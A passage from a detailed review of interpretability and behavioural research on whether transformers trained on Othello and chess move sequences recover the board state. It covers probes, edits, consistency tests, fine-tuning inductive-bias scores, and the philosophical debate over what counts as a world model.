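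Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer after the final token of a move and labelled pieces white or black. Karvonen probed the middle layers, at different tokens, and labelled pieces as the mover's or the opponent's.

The choice of layer probably explains most of the disagreement. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his smaller network, 7.7% of moves were legal after an edit to the first layer, 85.5% after the fifth and 42.5% after the last, compared with 41.0% without an edit. After the last layer, only a linear step remains before the output, and no weighted sum of the board's squares can determine which moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity probed the board at this point, where Karvonen's edits had almost no effect. Their joint training improved the board there too, which would explain why it did so little for the network's moves.

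*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* shows that the tokens and labels matter less. Its 12-layer network used nearly the same tokens as theirs and was trained on human games. Its probes used white and black labels and read the board best around the seventh and eighth layers. Edits made with these probes succeeded 88% of the time, against 41% with no edit. A random push of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, a control that the Othello edits lacked.

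The claim that probed boards have no causal role should therefore be limited to boards read from the last layer. The middle-layer results are compatible with the attacks, because edits measure what happens in typical positions, while an adversary looks for exceptions. A network may use its board in nearly all positions, even if other influences override it in the few that a search can find.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes* also compared activations after different histories that reach the same board. These activations were more alike than those from random pairs of histories, by about half to one standard deviation in the early layers and more than five in some of the deepest. This suggests that the network merges these histories more in deeper layers. But histories that reach the same board also have the same length and share most of their moves, and the comparison didn't control for either.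 The network can also accept different moves after two histories even when their activations are similar.

### The number of games and the kind of games

The two Othello networks don't show whether the championship network fails because it saw few games or because it saw expert ones. The chess networks help answer this question. The table covers only next-token networks, and its right-hand columns describe games against an adversary that moved at random.

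| Trained on | Illegal top moves on its own kind of game (%) | Games with any error (%) | Games with an identified illegal move (%) | Average moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 3.7 | 95 | 61 | 79 |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 3.6 | 82 | 72 | 65 |
| 10 million random games | 0.14 | 67 | 9 | 107 |
| 8 million Stockfish games | 0.23 | 15 | 12 | 52 |
| 16 million human games | 0.15 | 11 | 5 | 50 |

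Against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on 10 million random games made errors in 67% of games, and the one trained on 16 million human games made errors in 11%. Most of this gap has causes other than how well each kind of game teaches the rules. The human-game network's games were half as long, presumably because it soon checkmates a random opponent, so it had half as many chances to err. The random-game network also wrongly declared the game over in 16% of games, compared with 2% for the human-game network.

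The breakdown assigns the random-game network's remaining games, about 42%, to neither kind of error. Many of them probably ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly fail beyond that point, and they take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board. But these networks learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places that never occurred in training stay untrained, so a failure there is only weak evidence that they lack a board.

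If we count only identified illegal moves, both networks broke the rules about once in 500 to 600 replies. If all the unassigned errors were also illegal moves, the rates would be about 1.0% for the random-game network and 0.3% for the human-game one. The true rates could therefore be about the same or differ by up to a factor of three.

The number of training games makes a much larger difference. With 500,000 games, both kinds of training gave about 3.6% illegal moves, and with 8 million or more, every network was below 0.25%. The championship network fits this pattern because it had fewer games and a higher error rate. This supports Karvonen's guess that a small dataset explained the poor results on human Othello games.

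The network's familiarity with an opening also affects how often it makes errors. When Balogh and Jelasity started games from random openings that the human-game network had never seen, random moves caused errors in 24% of games after a 20-move opening and 50% after a 60-move one. The strongest adversary's success rate rose from 39% to 67% after the shorter opening and 86% after the longer one. This makes it more likely that the random openings in the compression test lowered the championship network's score.

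An Othello network trained on 20 million expert games could plausibly make almost no illegal moves and still fail the compression test, because its predictions might depend on the players' apparent skill as well as on the board. Karvonen's chess networks estimate the players' skill from the moves so far. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on an untrained network. This estimate affects play. After 20 random opening moves, the larger network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish dropped from 69.6% to 16.7%, and pushing its activations towards "high skill" raised it to 43.2%. Two histories that reach the same board can suggest different skill levels, which may be enough to shift the probabilities of borderline moves across the 1% threshold.

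The chess results also weaken the case that the synthetic Othello network has learned the rules well. The most similar chess network, trained on 10 million random games, broke the rules on only 0.14% of ordinary moves but still lost to the strongest adversary 97% of the time. The synthetic Othello network errs about a fourteenth as often on ordinary games and may hold up better, but its scores come from sampled histories and from detours, which were a weak attack in chess. Balogh and Jelasity's one-move search for illegal replies took about half a minute per game on one graphics processor. Running that search against the synthetic network would show whether the network's compression score of 0.98 reflects how well it learned the rules or a lack of hard tests.

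## Learning new tasks: whether the board guides generalisation

Probes, edits and compression tests all examine a network that has finished training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the compression test, examine how such a network learns a new task. They count a network as having the board as its world model if, after training on a few examples of a new task that depends only on the board, its predictions for other histories also depend only on the board.

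A few examples never determine a whole function, so a learner must fill in the rest according to some preference, called its *inductive bias*. By the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly, no preference is better than any other on average over all possible functions. A learner does well on the kinds of function it tends to choose, and a network that had learned Othello's state should tend to choose functions of the board.

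### Random labels for boards

The Othello version of the test runs as follows.

1. Collect a pool of histories and give each board they reach a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a fair coin. Histories that reach the same board share a label.
2. *Fine-tune* the network, which means continuing its training on a new and usually small dataset. Here the dataset is 100 labelled histories, and training runs for 100 steps.
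3. Record the fine-tuned network's predicted label for 2,000 histories.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A board that appears in none of the 100 examples has no correct prediction, so the test does not measure accuracy. It measures whether the network's guesses follow the board. Let m(h) be the fine-tuned network's prediction after history h, and b(h) the board. The two scores are

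same-board score = P( m(h) = m(h′) given b(h) = b(h′) ),

different-board score = 1 − P( m(h) = m(h′) given b(h) ≠ b(h′) ),

averaged over pairs of histories and over the 100 sets of labels. Vafa and colleagues call them R-IB and D-IB, for inductive bias towards respecting and towards distinguishing state. They parallel compression and distinction, but they compare the answers to a newly learned task instead of the moves a network accepts.

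For example, the history C4, C3, D3 reaches the same board as D3, C3, C4, which we can call X. The histories F5, F6, E6 and E6, F6, F5 both reach Y, which is X rotated by 180 degrees. Suppose the fine-tuning examples include the first history of each pair, and four rounds of labels give these predictions.

| Labels (X, Y) | C4, C3, D3 | D3, C3, C4 | F5, F6, E6 | E6, F6, F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
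| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second round, the network fails to carry Y's label over to the other history that reaches Y. Each of the four rounds has two same-board pairs and four different-board pairs. The predictions agree in seven of the eight same-board cases, so the same-board score is 0.875. They differ in six of the sixteen different-board cases, so the different-board score is 0.375. A perfect learner would score 1 on same-board pairs but only 0.5 on different-board pairs, because two random labels agree half the time.

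The published scores are on a stretched scale, and the paper contradicts itself about which end is which. The caption of the results table puts perfect performance at 1 and an uninformative network at 0, while the appendix reverses these values. The caption must be right, because one untrained network has a same-board score of 0.228. If that were a raw share of agreement, the network's predictions for identical boards would agree much less often than coin tosses. On the natural reading of the caption, the same-board score is doubled and then reduced by 1, and the different-board score is doubled, so the network in the example would get 0.75 on both.

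### Scores for five architectures

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games to predict the next move: a 12-layer transformer (larger than Othello-GPT), a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also carries a hidden state. The networks' top moves were legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time. (The main text gives about 90%, apparently by mistake.) For comparison, they fine-tuned networks with random initial parameters in the same way.

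| Network | Same board, from scratch | Same board, after next-move training | Different boards, from scratch | Different boards, after next-move training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining the transformer to predict moves in 20 million games did not change its same-board score and lowered its different-board score by a quarter. Its predictions for two histories with the same board agree about 85% of the time with or without pretraining. For two different boards, they agree 58% of the time without pretraining and 69% of the time with it. Pretraining raised the same-board score of the other four architectures and lowered the different-board score of all five.

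The untrained transformer's score of 0.708 shows that a network can do quite well without knowing how Othello works. Histories that reach the same board early in a game usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that represented only which squares players had used, and not the order, would appear to respect the board. Vafa and colleagues saw this problem and built their pool from every legal ordering of the moves behind a single ten-move board, which gave 210 openings. But the pool also includes each opening's shorter beginnings, so nine in ten of its 2,100 histories are shorter than ten moves. Different beginnings often use different squares, so the shortcut still works for much of the pool. The pool also contains no histories longer than ten moves.

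The same-board and different-board scores depend heavily on the number of labelled histories, so one pair of scores holds only for the number used. With only 10 histories, the trained transformer scored 0.862 on the same board and 0.363 on different boards, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853. With more examples, the model goes from giving nearly every history the same label to fitting individual histories.

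The result is clearer in a much smaller world, a *lattice*, where a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of a few positions, and the network receives only the moves as input. The networks scored well on both measures with two or three positions, and the scores dropped as the line grew to five. At five positions, next-move training still raised both scores for every architecture except the transformer, whose different-board score fell from 0.742 to 0.677.

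### Counting discs

Random labels are an artificial task, so Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three sensible tasks: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and whether black has more of the edge discs. All three depend only on the board. These datasets have an answer for every position in a game, unlike the random-label examples.

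| Accuracy (%) | More black or white, from scratch | More black or white, after next-move training | Top or bottom half, from scratch | Top or bottom half, after next-move training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 85.6 |
| LSTM | 78.6 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 92.7 |
| Transformer | 75.4 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Mamba | 81.6 | 93.7 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 97.6 |

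Next-move training helped every network on every task, including the third, where the transformer's score rose from 96.7% to 99.6%. On the majority task, it cut the transformer's errors from 24.6% to 4.4%. Counting colours requires knowing which discs have flipped, so the networks carried over some information about the board from the old task to the new one. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

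Vafa and colleagues argue that the two kinds of result fit together, because networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on these tasks. They divide the same-board score by 1 minus the different-board score and report "unsigned" correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse.

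One network, the RNN trained from scratch, accounts for much of the effect. Its predictions are close to random, which gives it a different-board score of 0.990 and a ratio of about 23, while every other network's ratio is between 1.4 and 4.5. Without it, the correlations are still negative, between −0.4 and −0.6. A caption in the paper defines the ratio differently, as the same-board score divided by the different-board score. That version correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.7 on the majority task, but it is higher for networks that fail to tell boards apart. The published scores therefore don't support the claim that the random-label test predicts how well a network learns useful functions of the board.

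### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by board, they may generalise by some coarser grouping. Vafa and colleagues suggest the *next-move partition*, which groups together boards with the same set of legal next moves.

Different boards can have the same legal next moves, even after the first move of a game. If Black opens on C4, the black discs are on C4, D4, E4 and D5. If Black opens on D3, they are on D3, D4, D5 and E4. In both cases White has only E5 and may play C3, C5 or E3, so the difference between the boards is irrelevant for predicting White's reply. It matters on the following move. If White plays C3, Black can play C4 after the D3 opening but not after the C4 opening, because that square is already full. Black's other two openings, E6 and F5, both allow replies on D6, F4 and F6.

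To test the idea, Vafa and colleagues split the different-board score in two, according to whether the two boards share their legal moves.

| Different-board score after next-move training | Boards with the same legal moves | Boards with different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

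Every network is moderately more likely to give two boards the same label if they have the same legal moves. The transformer gives the same prediction for about 77% of pairs with the same legal moves and 69% of pairs with different ones. A network that generalised labels only according to which moves are legal would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the second.

The partition also can't explain the low different-board scores in the main results. The transformer scored 0.624 overall and 0.625 on boards with different legal moves, so pairs that share their legal moves must make up only about 1% of the total. Nearly all of its failures to tell boards apart involve boards that the partition would separate. The paper doesn't split the scores this way for networks trained from scratch, so some of the gap between the two kinds of pair may come from the boards themselves. Two boards with the same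 legal moves are probably more alike than two random boards, and any learner might treat them more alike.

The second piece of evidence comes from a Mamba network trained to predict next moves, which Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned to output the whole board. The network often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its predicted board frequently matched those on the true board. They say the network recovers "enough of" the board to work out the next move. They show this only for Mamba, and they don't report how often boards with the same number of random errors would keep the right legal moves. That comparison would be useful because some errors don't change the legal moves.

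*Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), MIT's account of the work, goes further and reports that the models do badly at inferring the arrangement of the pieces. For transformers trained on random games, this conflicts with the results from linear probes, which classify nearly every square correctly.

### Why a network learns squares it does not need yet

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, a follow-up on transformers by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, explains how both findings can hold. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and divided the squares on each board into those that affect the legal next moves and those that don't. Linear probes read the first kind better at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

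They then traced the source of the training signal for each kind of square. The training adjustments that shape the vector at a given position can come from three sources. The *direct* part comes from predicting the next move. The *pre-cached* part comes from predicting later moves, since those predictions use the vector through attention. The *shared* part arises because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so whatever it learns for one position it also computes at the others.

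For squares that affect the next move, the direct part of the training signal pushed the network towards its final encoding of the square. For the other squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7). The network still learns those squares because the pre-cached and shared parts were positive for them (0.6 to 3.1 and 2.9 to 9.9). The total signal was about twice as strong for squares that affect the next move as for the others.

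This is better evidence for a bias towards the next-move partition than the fine-tuning scores, because it includes a mechanism and doesn't depend on random labels. It also shows that the bias is a matter of degree. Next-move training favours encoding the whole board, but it more strongly favours encoding the part needed to predict the next move.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

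Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so the test itself might damage the network and cause a poor result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models* by replicating another experiment from the 2025 paper. In that experiment, a transformer trained on planetary orbits failed to learn the force of gravity from a few examples.

Internò and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the force from such a transformer, on 50 test sets unlike the training data. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between predicted and true force was 0.05. A linear probe trained on one of the later layers of the unchanged network reached 0.91. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read. Fine-tuning mainly altered the middle and later layers, which then encoded the planet's speed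 and distance less well. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the masses varied widely in the original training.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In one supernova simulation, the original network predicted badly, and a linear probe for internal energy had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network to predict internal energy.

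Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on Othello. In the published variations, the transformer's same-board score was 0.775 after 10 steps of fine-tuning, 0.712 after 50 and 0.714 after 500. If fine-tuning gradually erased the board representation, the score should have kept falling. Fine-tuning could still damage the representation in the first few steps. Freezing the network and training only a new output layer on the random labels would settle whether it does.

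Vafa and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of the objection. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a prediction rule, so they want to measure what fine-tuning does to the network. A network that loses its encoding of the board when it learns a new task isn't using the board to learn that task. But on this definition, a low score isn't evidence that the network lacked this encoding before fine-tuning.

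*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the orbital failure and looks for its cause in the original training. The 2025 experiment split coordinates into thousands of separate tokens, so the network could treat two nearby points as unrelated. The 2026 paper's remedies include predicting coordinates as continuous numbers and making the predictions robust to noise. These don't carry over to Othello, where the moves are discrete.

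### Whether learning uses what the network encodes

A board could also survive fine-tuning intact without guiding what the network learns. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that this can happen with a map of cities. Park trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks saw only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. In a network trained on all seven kinds of question, the cities formed a recognisable world map along the two main directions of variation in the activations.

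Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, mixing in the original data so that it wouldn't lose what it had already learned. A network that stored each new city as a point on its map should have been able to answer all seven kinds of question. Training on angle questions improved it on all the other kinds, but training on distance questions only taught it to answer distance questions about the new cities.

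Both runs started from the same network with the same readable map, so whether learning used the map depended on the task, and the same may be true of Othello. If random labels are like Park's distances, a low score on them doesn't show how the network would learn other functions of the board, and the gains on the disc-counting tasks suggest that it would learn some of them well. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), which builds on Park's setup, attributes differences in fine-tuning generalisation to the representation that a particular pretraining run happens to produce. If Othello networks vary as much between runs, scores from a single network of each architecture are less informative than their standard errors suggest.

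### What random labels ask of a learner

Random labels for different boards are unrelated, which is true of almost no useful function. For example, two boards that differ in one disc usually have the same majority colour, and a sensible learner would expect most new tasks to give them the same answer. A learner with that expectation gets a worse different-board score.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Write each board as a list of 64 numbers, +1 for the mover's discs, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for empty squares, and suppose that a learner labels boards with a random linear rule on these numbers. It then gives two boards different labels with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their lists. After ten moves, a board holds 14 discs. If two such boards differ only in the colour of one disc, then

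cos θ = (13 − 1)/14 ≈ 0.86,

so θ is about 31° and the labels differ only 17% of the time. On the published scale, that is a different-board score of 0.34, from a learner that uses the board and nothing else. The boards in the Othello pool all come from the same ten squares and the four central ones, so many of them are close together.

For orbits, Vafa and colleagues compare the network with an oracle restricted to simple functions of the true state, and expect similar predictions for similar states. For the Othello scores, they use no such oracle and treat boards only as identical or different.

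This objection does not apply to the same-board score, because the learner in the calculation gives each board the same label whatever moves led to it, and so would score exactly 1. The trained transformer scored only 0.703, so some of what it learned from the 100 examples depended on the order of the moves as well as on the board. It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary tasks, since a network trained to fit arbitrary labels may rely on details of individual histories that it would ignore if the labels followed a simple rule. Labelling each board by the contents of one square, chosen afresh in each round, would replace the arbitrary labels without changing the rest of the test.

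## Which criterion should decide whether the state was recovered

Probes, edits, consistency tests and new tasks can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Researchers who trust one of them over the others usually also have a view about what a world model is. Some think it is a structure inside the network, some think it is a pattern in the network's behaviour, and others think the question needs more than one answer.

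### A world model as a simple image of the world

The most explicit definition from within Othello-GPT research is in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a 2025 note by Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who all worked on the first Othello-GPT paper. Its parts, applied to Othello, are as follows.

- W is the world, here the game so far and its board.
- X is the data, here the list of moves. A function α produces X from W by writing the moves down.
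- Z is the activations at some layer. The first part of the network, f₁, computes them from X.
- Y is the output, a score for each move. The rest of the network, f₂, computes it from Z.
- M is a simplified picture of the world, here the label "mine", "yours" or "empty" for each square. A function φ₁ reads M from the world, and a probe g reads it from Z.

The network contains the world model M if, for every state w of the world,

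g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w).

In words, reading the squares from the activations gives the same result as looking at the board. Both g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand, such as linear functions for g. Otherwise g could be any function, φ₁ could be whatever g computes, and every network would qualify.

Further conditions rule out cases where M is present for uninteresting reasons. One is that M must be *learned*, which requires that no equally simple function could read it directly from the data. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital, so finding that map inside a language model doesn't show that the network learned it. In Othello, a weighted sum of the moves shows which squares are occupied, so only the colours of the discs can count as learned.

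M is *emergent* only if no simple function can compute it from the output. In a network that rates the mood of a text, mood isn't emergent because the output already gives it. The board state in Othello meets this condition because different boards can allow the same next moves, so the output doesn't determine the board.

M is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Let h pick out that aspect, such as which moves have more than 1% probability. Then there must be a function φ₂, here the rule for legal moves, with

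h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

The note requires the equations to hold only approximately, and how closely depends on the context. It also allows for *local* world models, which hold for some states of the world but not others.

### The case for looking inside

The argument for an internal criterion has three premises.

1. A system can predict a game perfectly without modelling it.
2. Whether a system models the game therefore depends on how it produces its predictions.
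3. Probes and edits show how it produces them.

The usual evidence that perfect prediction doesn't require a model is a look-up table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 possible histories, counting the empty one, but only 5,478 positions. A table with one row per history therefore stores the average position about a hundred times, and nothing in it marks the copies as the same position.

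In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence. He rejected the view that intelligence is a disposition to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Under that view, whether a system is intelligent doesn't depend on which questions a judge thinks of, just as the definition of recovery used by Vafa and colleagues covers every legal history and not only a sample. Block's counterexample is a machine that answers from an enormous stored table. It responds as an intelligent person would, but Block holds that it has no intelligence, so how a system processes information must matter too.

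The synthetic network is not a plain table of this kind. Othello has about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ histories after twenty moves, and the network has 25.3 million parameters, so each parameter would have to account for some 14 billion histories. The impossibility of building such a table for Othello doesn't affect the argument, which is only that perfect prediction does not imply a model. In a small world, or for the opening moves of a large one, storing the answers is practical.

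#### Whether the inner workings matter

A behaviourist can accept that the table is possible but deny that its inner workings matter. Block cites the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language would have as much claim as a human speaker to implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning for that language, whatever the robot's mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that the problem is its linguistic behaviour.

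In Othello, a behaviourist could say that a complete table and a real model differ in what they can do outside the game. Adding a label to one row of the table would not help it label another row that leads to the same board, so the table would fail the test of learning new tasks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly argue for looking inside a system because doing so can show whether good performance will extend beyond the cases already tested. On this account, the inner workings matter because they predict untested behaviour, and a behaviourist could accept that.

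An experiment on arithmetic shows that a transformer can learn to do more than memorise its training examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Neel Nanda and others trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network soon answered all its training sums correctly but failed on the rest of the 12,769 possible sums, as a lookup table of the training sums would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

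The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. They disabled either this mechanism or everything else at different points in training, and found that the mechanism had formed before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Examining the network's internals therefore revealed the change before its outputs did.

Block also warns that if we met Martians who behaved as we do, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent because their minds turned out to work by quite different mechanisms. The same warning applies to probes. An internal criterion that required the board to be recorded as black and white would have wrongly failed the synthetic network, which records "mine" and "yours" instead.

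#### Whether probes and edits show how a network works

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want to exclude the look-up table, but a pure look-up table can meet every condition their equations set. Suppose a network for short Othello games has a middle layer with one unit for each legal history. The unit for the current history is 1 and all the others are 0, and each unit raises the scores of the moves that are legal after its history. A linear probe can read the board perfectly, because for each label of a square it can give a weight of 1 to every history after which the square has that label. No linear function of the moves gives the colours, and the legal moves don't reveal the board, so M is learned and emergent. M also completely determines the legal moves, so it is causal.

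(In tic-tac-toe the "learned" condition would exclude the table, but for an unrelated reason. Marks never change, so a weighted sum of the moves and their places in the list already gives the board, and every other tic-tac-toe network would fail too.)

Researchers' tests of the definition exclude the lookup table, which has one unit for each history. A probe trained on some histories gets no information about the units for others, so it does no better than a constant guess on new histories. Adding the probe's "mine" direction for a square turns on the units for every history in which the mover holds that square, so the output becomes a blend of the legal moves from all those histories. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* also borrows a control from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which f₁ is replaced by a random function into a space of the same size to see whether a probe does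 as well. With the table it would, because a probe works equally well on a random code with as many numbers as there are histories.

The internal evidence for the synthetic network is good because the network does well on each of these checks. The existence of a linear readout adds little to that evidence.

### What neuroscientists can infer from decoding

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on recorded activity, and some treat a successful classifier as evidence of what the brain represents. *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on brain imaging, states that decoding significantly above chance reveals the content of brain representations. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They accept a modest notion of representation, in which an internal state represents something if it carries information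 about that thing and the system uses the state for that information. But they object that researchers rarely know which information a classifier used, and so can't assume that the brain uses the same information.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where cells are known to respond to the orientation of lines. Classifiers can read orientation from brain scans of this region, but a scan measures blocks of tissue more than two millimetres across, which is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode orientation. The classifier may instead be using a slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns, a bias in how the region maps the visual field, or activity from the edges of the picture, even though the region does represent orientation.

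Classifiers decode motion more accurately from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half the cells are sensitive to motion, than from a neighbouring area where most cells encode its direction. Ranking regions by decoding accuracy can therefore put them in the wrong order.

Coarse measurements aren't a problem for Othello networks, because researchers record every activation exactly, and they can also compare a trained network with an untrained one. But the main point of the criticism still applies. The linear black/white probe on the synthetic network got most of its accuracy from knowing which squares were occupied, and in chess an almost perfectly readable board in the last layer did not make the network's moves more reliable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the general case as a network whose activations have two parts, one containing a world model and the other containing everything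 that the later layers read.

The usual way to test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes is to edit the representation and see whether the output changes. The 2025 definition builds on Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, which it cites for this practice. Such edits supply the evidence of use that Ritchie and colleagues find missing. They don't show that the network uses nothing else, so decoding and use together don't guarantee consistent behaviour.

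### The case for testing behaviour

The argument for a behavioural criterion also has three premises.

1. The state of a world is whatever determines what can happen next.
2. A network has recovered the state if, after every history, it accepts exactly the continuations that the state allows.
3. Researchers can test this from outputs alone, without choosing a layer, a probe or a way of coding the state.

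Defining the state by what can happen next leaves out things that people would call part of the world. Keller's two finished games count as the same state even though Black won one and White the other, so a network could recover the state perfectly under this definition without any record of who had won. Ending every game with a token for the winner would fix this, because the two histories would then allow different continuations and become different states. The definition is sound, but it makes the state depend on what the researcher includes in the sequences.

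Equating recovery with accepting the right continuations has two serious problems if the aim is to find out whether a network has worked out the rules. A complete table of histories would pass, and an ideal predictor of expert play could fail. These are not problems if the aim is to use the network as a source of legal sequences, because the table would serve that purpose and the predictor would not. Comparing a network with the ideal predictor for its own training data can address the second problem, but nobody knows the ideal predictor for human games.

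#### Testing without looking inside

Consistency tests have the advantage of not requiring choices about layers and probes, and this is clearest with language models that outsiders can't inspect. Vafa and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1" followed by "B is in seat 2" leads to the same state as "A is in seat 1" followed by "C is in seat 3", because both allow only the order A, B, C. The researchers gave a model two such sets of statements and asked whether each of up to five further statements was possible.

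GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats, but it gave the same judgments on the further statements for only 21% of the pairs. The best score was 53%, for a version of Qwen 1.5, although the paper's text says that no model scored above 40%. If GPT-4's mistakes were independent, it would get its score by misjudging about one statement in six. That is a high error rate for a model that solved every ordinary puzzle, and a researcher could find it without access to activations.

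The test still requires the researcher to know the automaton, which is easy for three seats and impossible for most of the world. Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation but suspect that the ideas extend to richer settings. Probes have a similar limitation, since someone must label every example correctly. But a test of all legal continuations requires the full rules, while a probe can test for one feature, such as whether a review is positive, even when nobody knows them.

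Behavioural tests also require choosing a threshold and a sample, instead of a layer and a probe. The threshold matters a lot for networks trained on human choices. Researchers who have the probabilities could avoid it by measuring how much a network's predictions differ after two equivalent histories, instead of checking whether each move's probability exceeds 1%. The sample matters because a network can pass on random histories and fail on ones that an adversary picks, as the chess networks did. Block makes a related point about Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. It was good at fooling people in short conversations but rarely fooled for long anyone who set out to explore its limits.

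Behavioural tests are weakest at explaining failures. The Manhattan network would get the same compression score whether its map was wrong or it used a correct map badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas could argue for the second explanation only because they examined the network's internals.

### The case for degrees

A third group of researchers rejects the demand for a single verdict. Their argument is as follows.

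1. One network can perform a task by several mechanisms at once.
2. These mechanisms capture the world to different degrees.
3. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole network therefore leaves out what matters most.

Few people dispute that a world model and simpler heuristics coexist in the network. Beckmann and Queloz point to signs that Othello-GPT relies less on its board near the end of a game, when simpler rules are enough. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg read the same evidence as a world model that only partly explains the network's behaviour. Late in the game, the heuristics help produce the network's predictions rather than only adding noise, so the combination is not just an imperfect world model.

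#### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort the mechanisms into three levels by the kind of understanding they could support. *Conceptual understanding* means having one internal feature for the many ways a thing can appear. *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting features into facts and updating them as the world changes. *Principled understanding* means having a compact mechanism that generates the facts, as in the network that adds angles. They place Othello-GPT at the middle level.

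They defend this against a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. A classifier with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT, that the probe's directions are arranged much like the squares of the board, and that editing the network's internal board changes its moves.

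Editing is the strongest of these replies. Linear readability depends on the probe working on new histories, as the table with one unit per history shows. The resemblance to the board is weak evidence, as they partly concede. They projected each square's direction onto a plane and found neighbouring squares next to each other, but they didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement. Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of it in probes on random projections of the moves. An ordinary program could also track the board perfectly with the squares stored in any order.

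Beckmann and Queloz's discussion of the championship network shows the risk in a graded account of understanding. In the saliency maps, the network's top move depends on many squares that don't affect whether the move is legal, and they take this sensitivity to the whole board as a hallmark of understanding. But a network that often confuses legal and illegal moves, as this one does, could produce the same maps. Each level on a scale of understanding needs a test that a confused network would fail, and a broad saliency map doesn't provide one.

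#### What a model should be able to do

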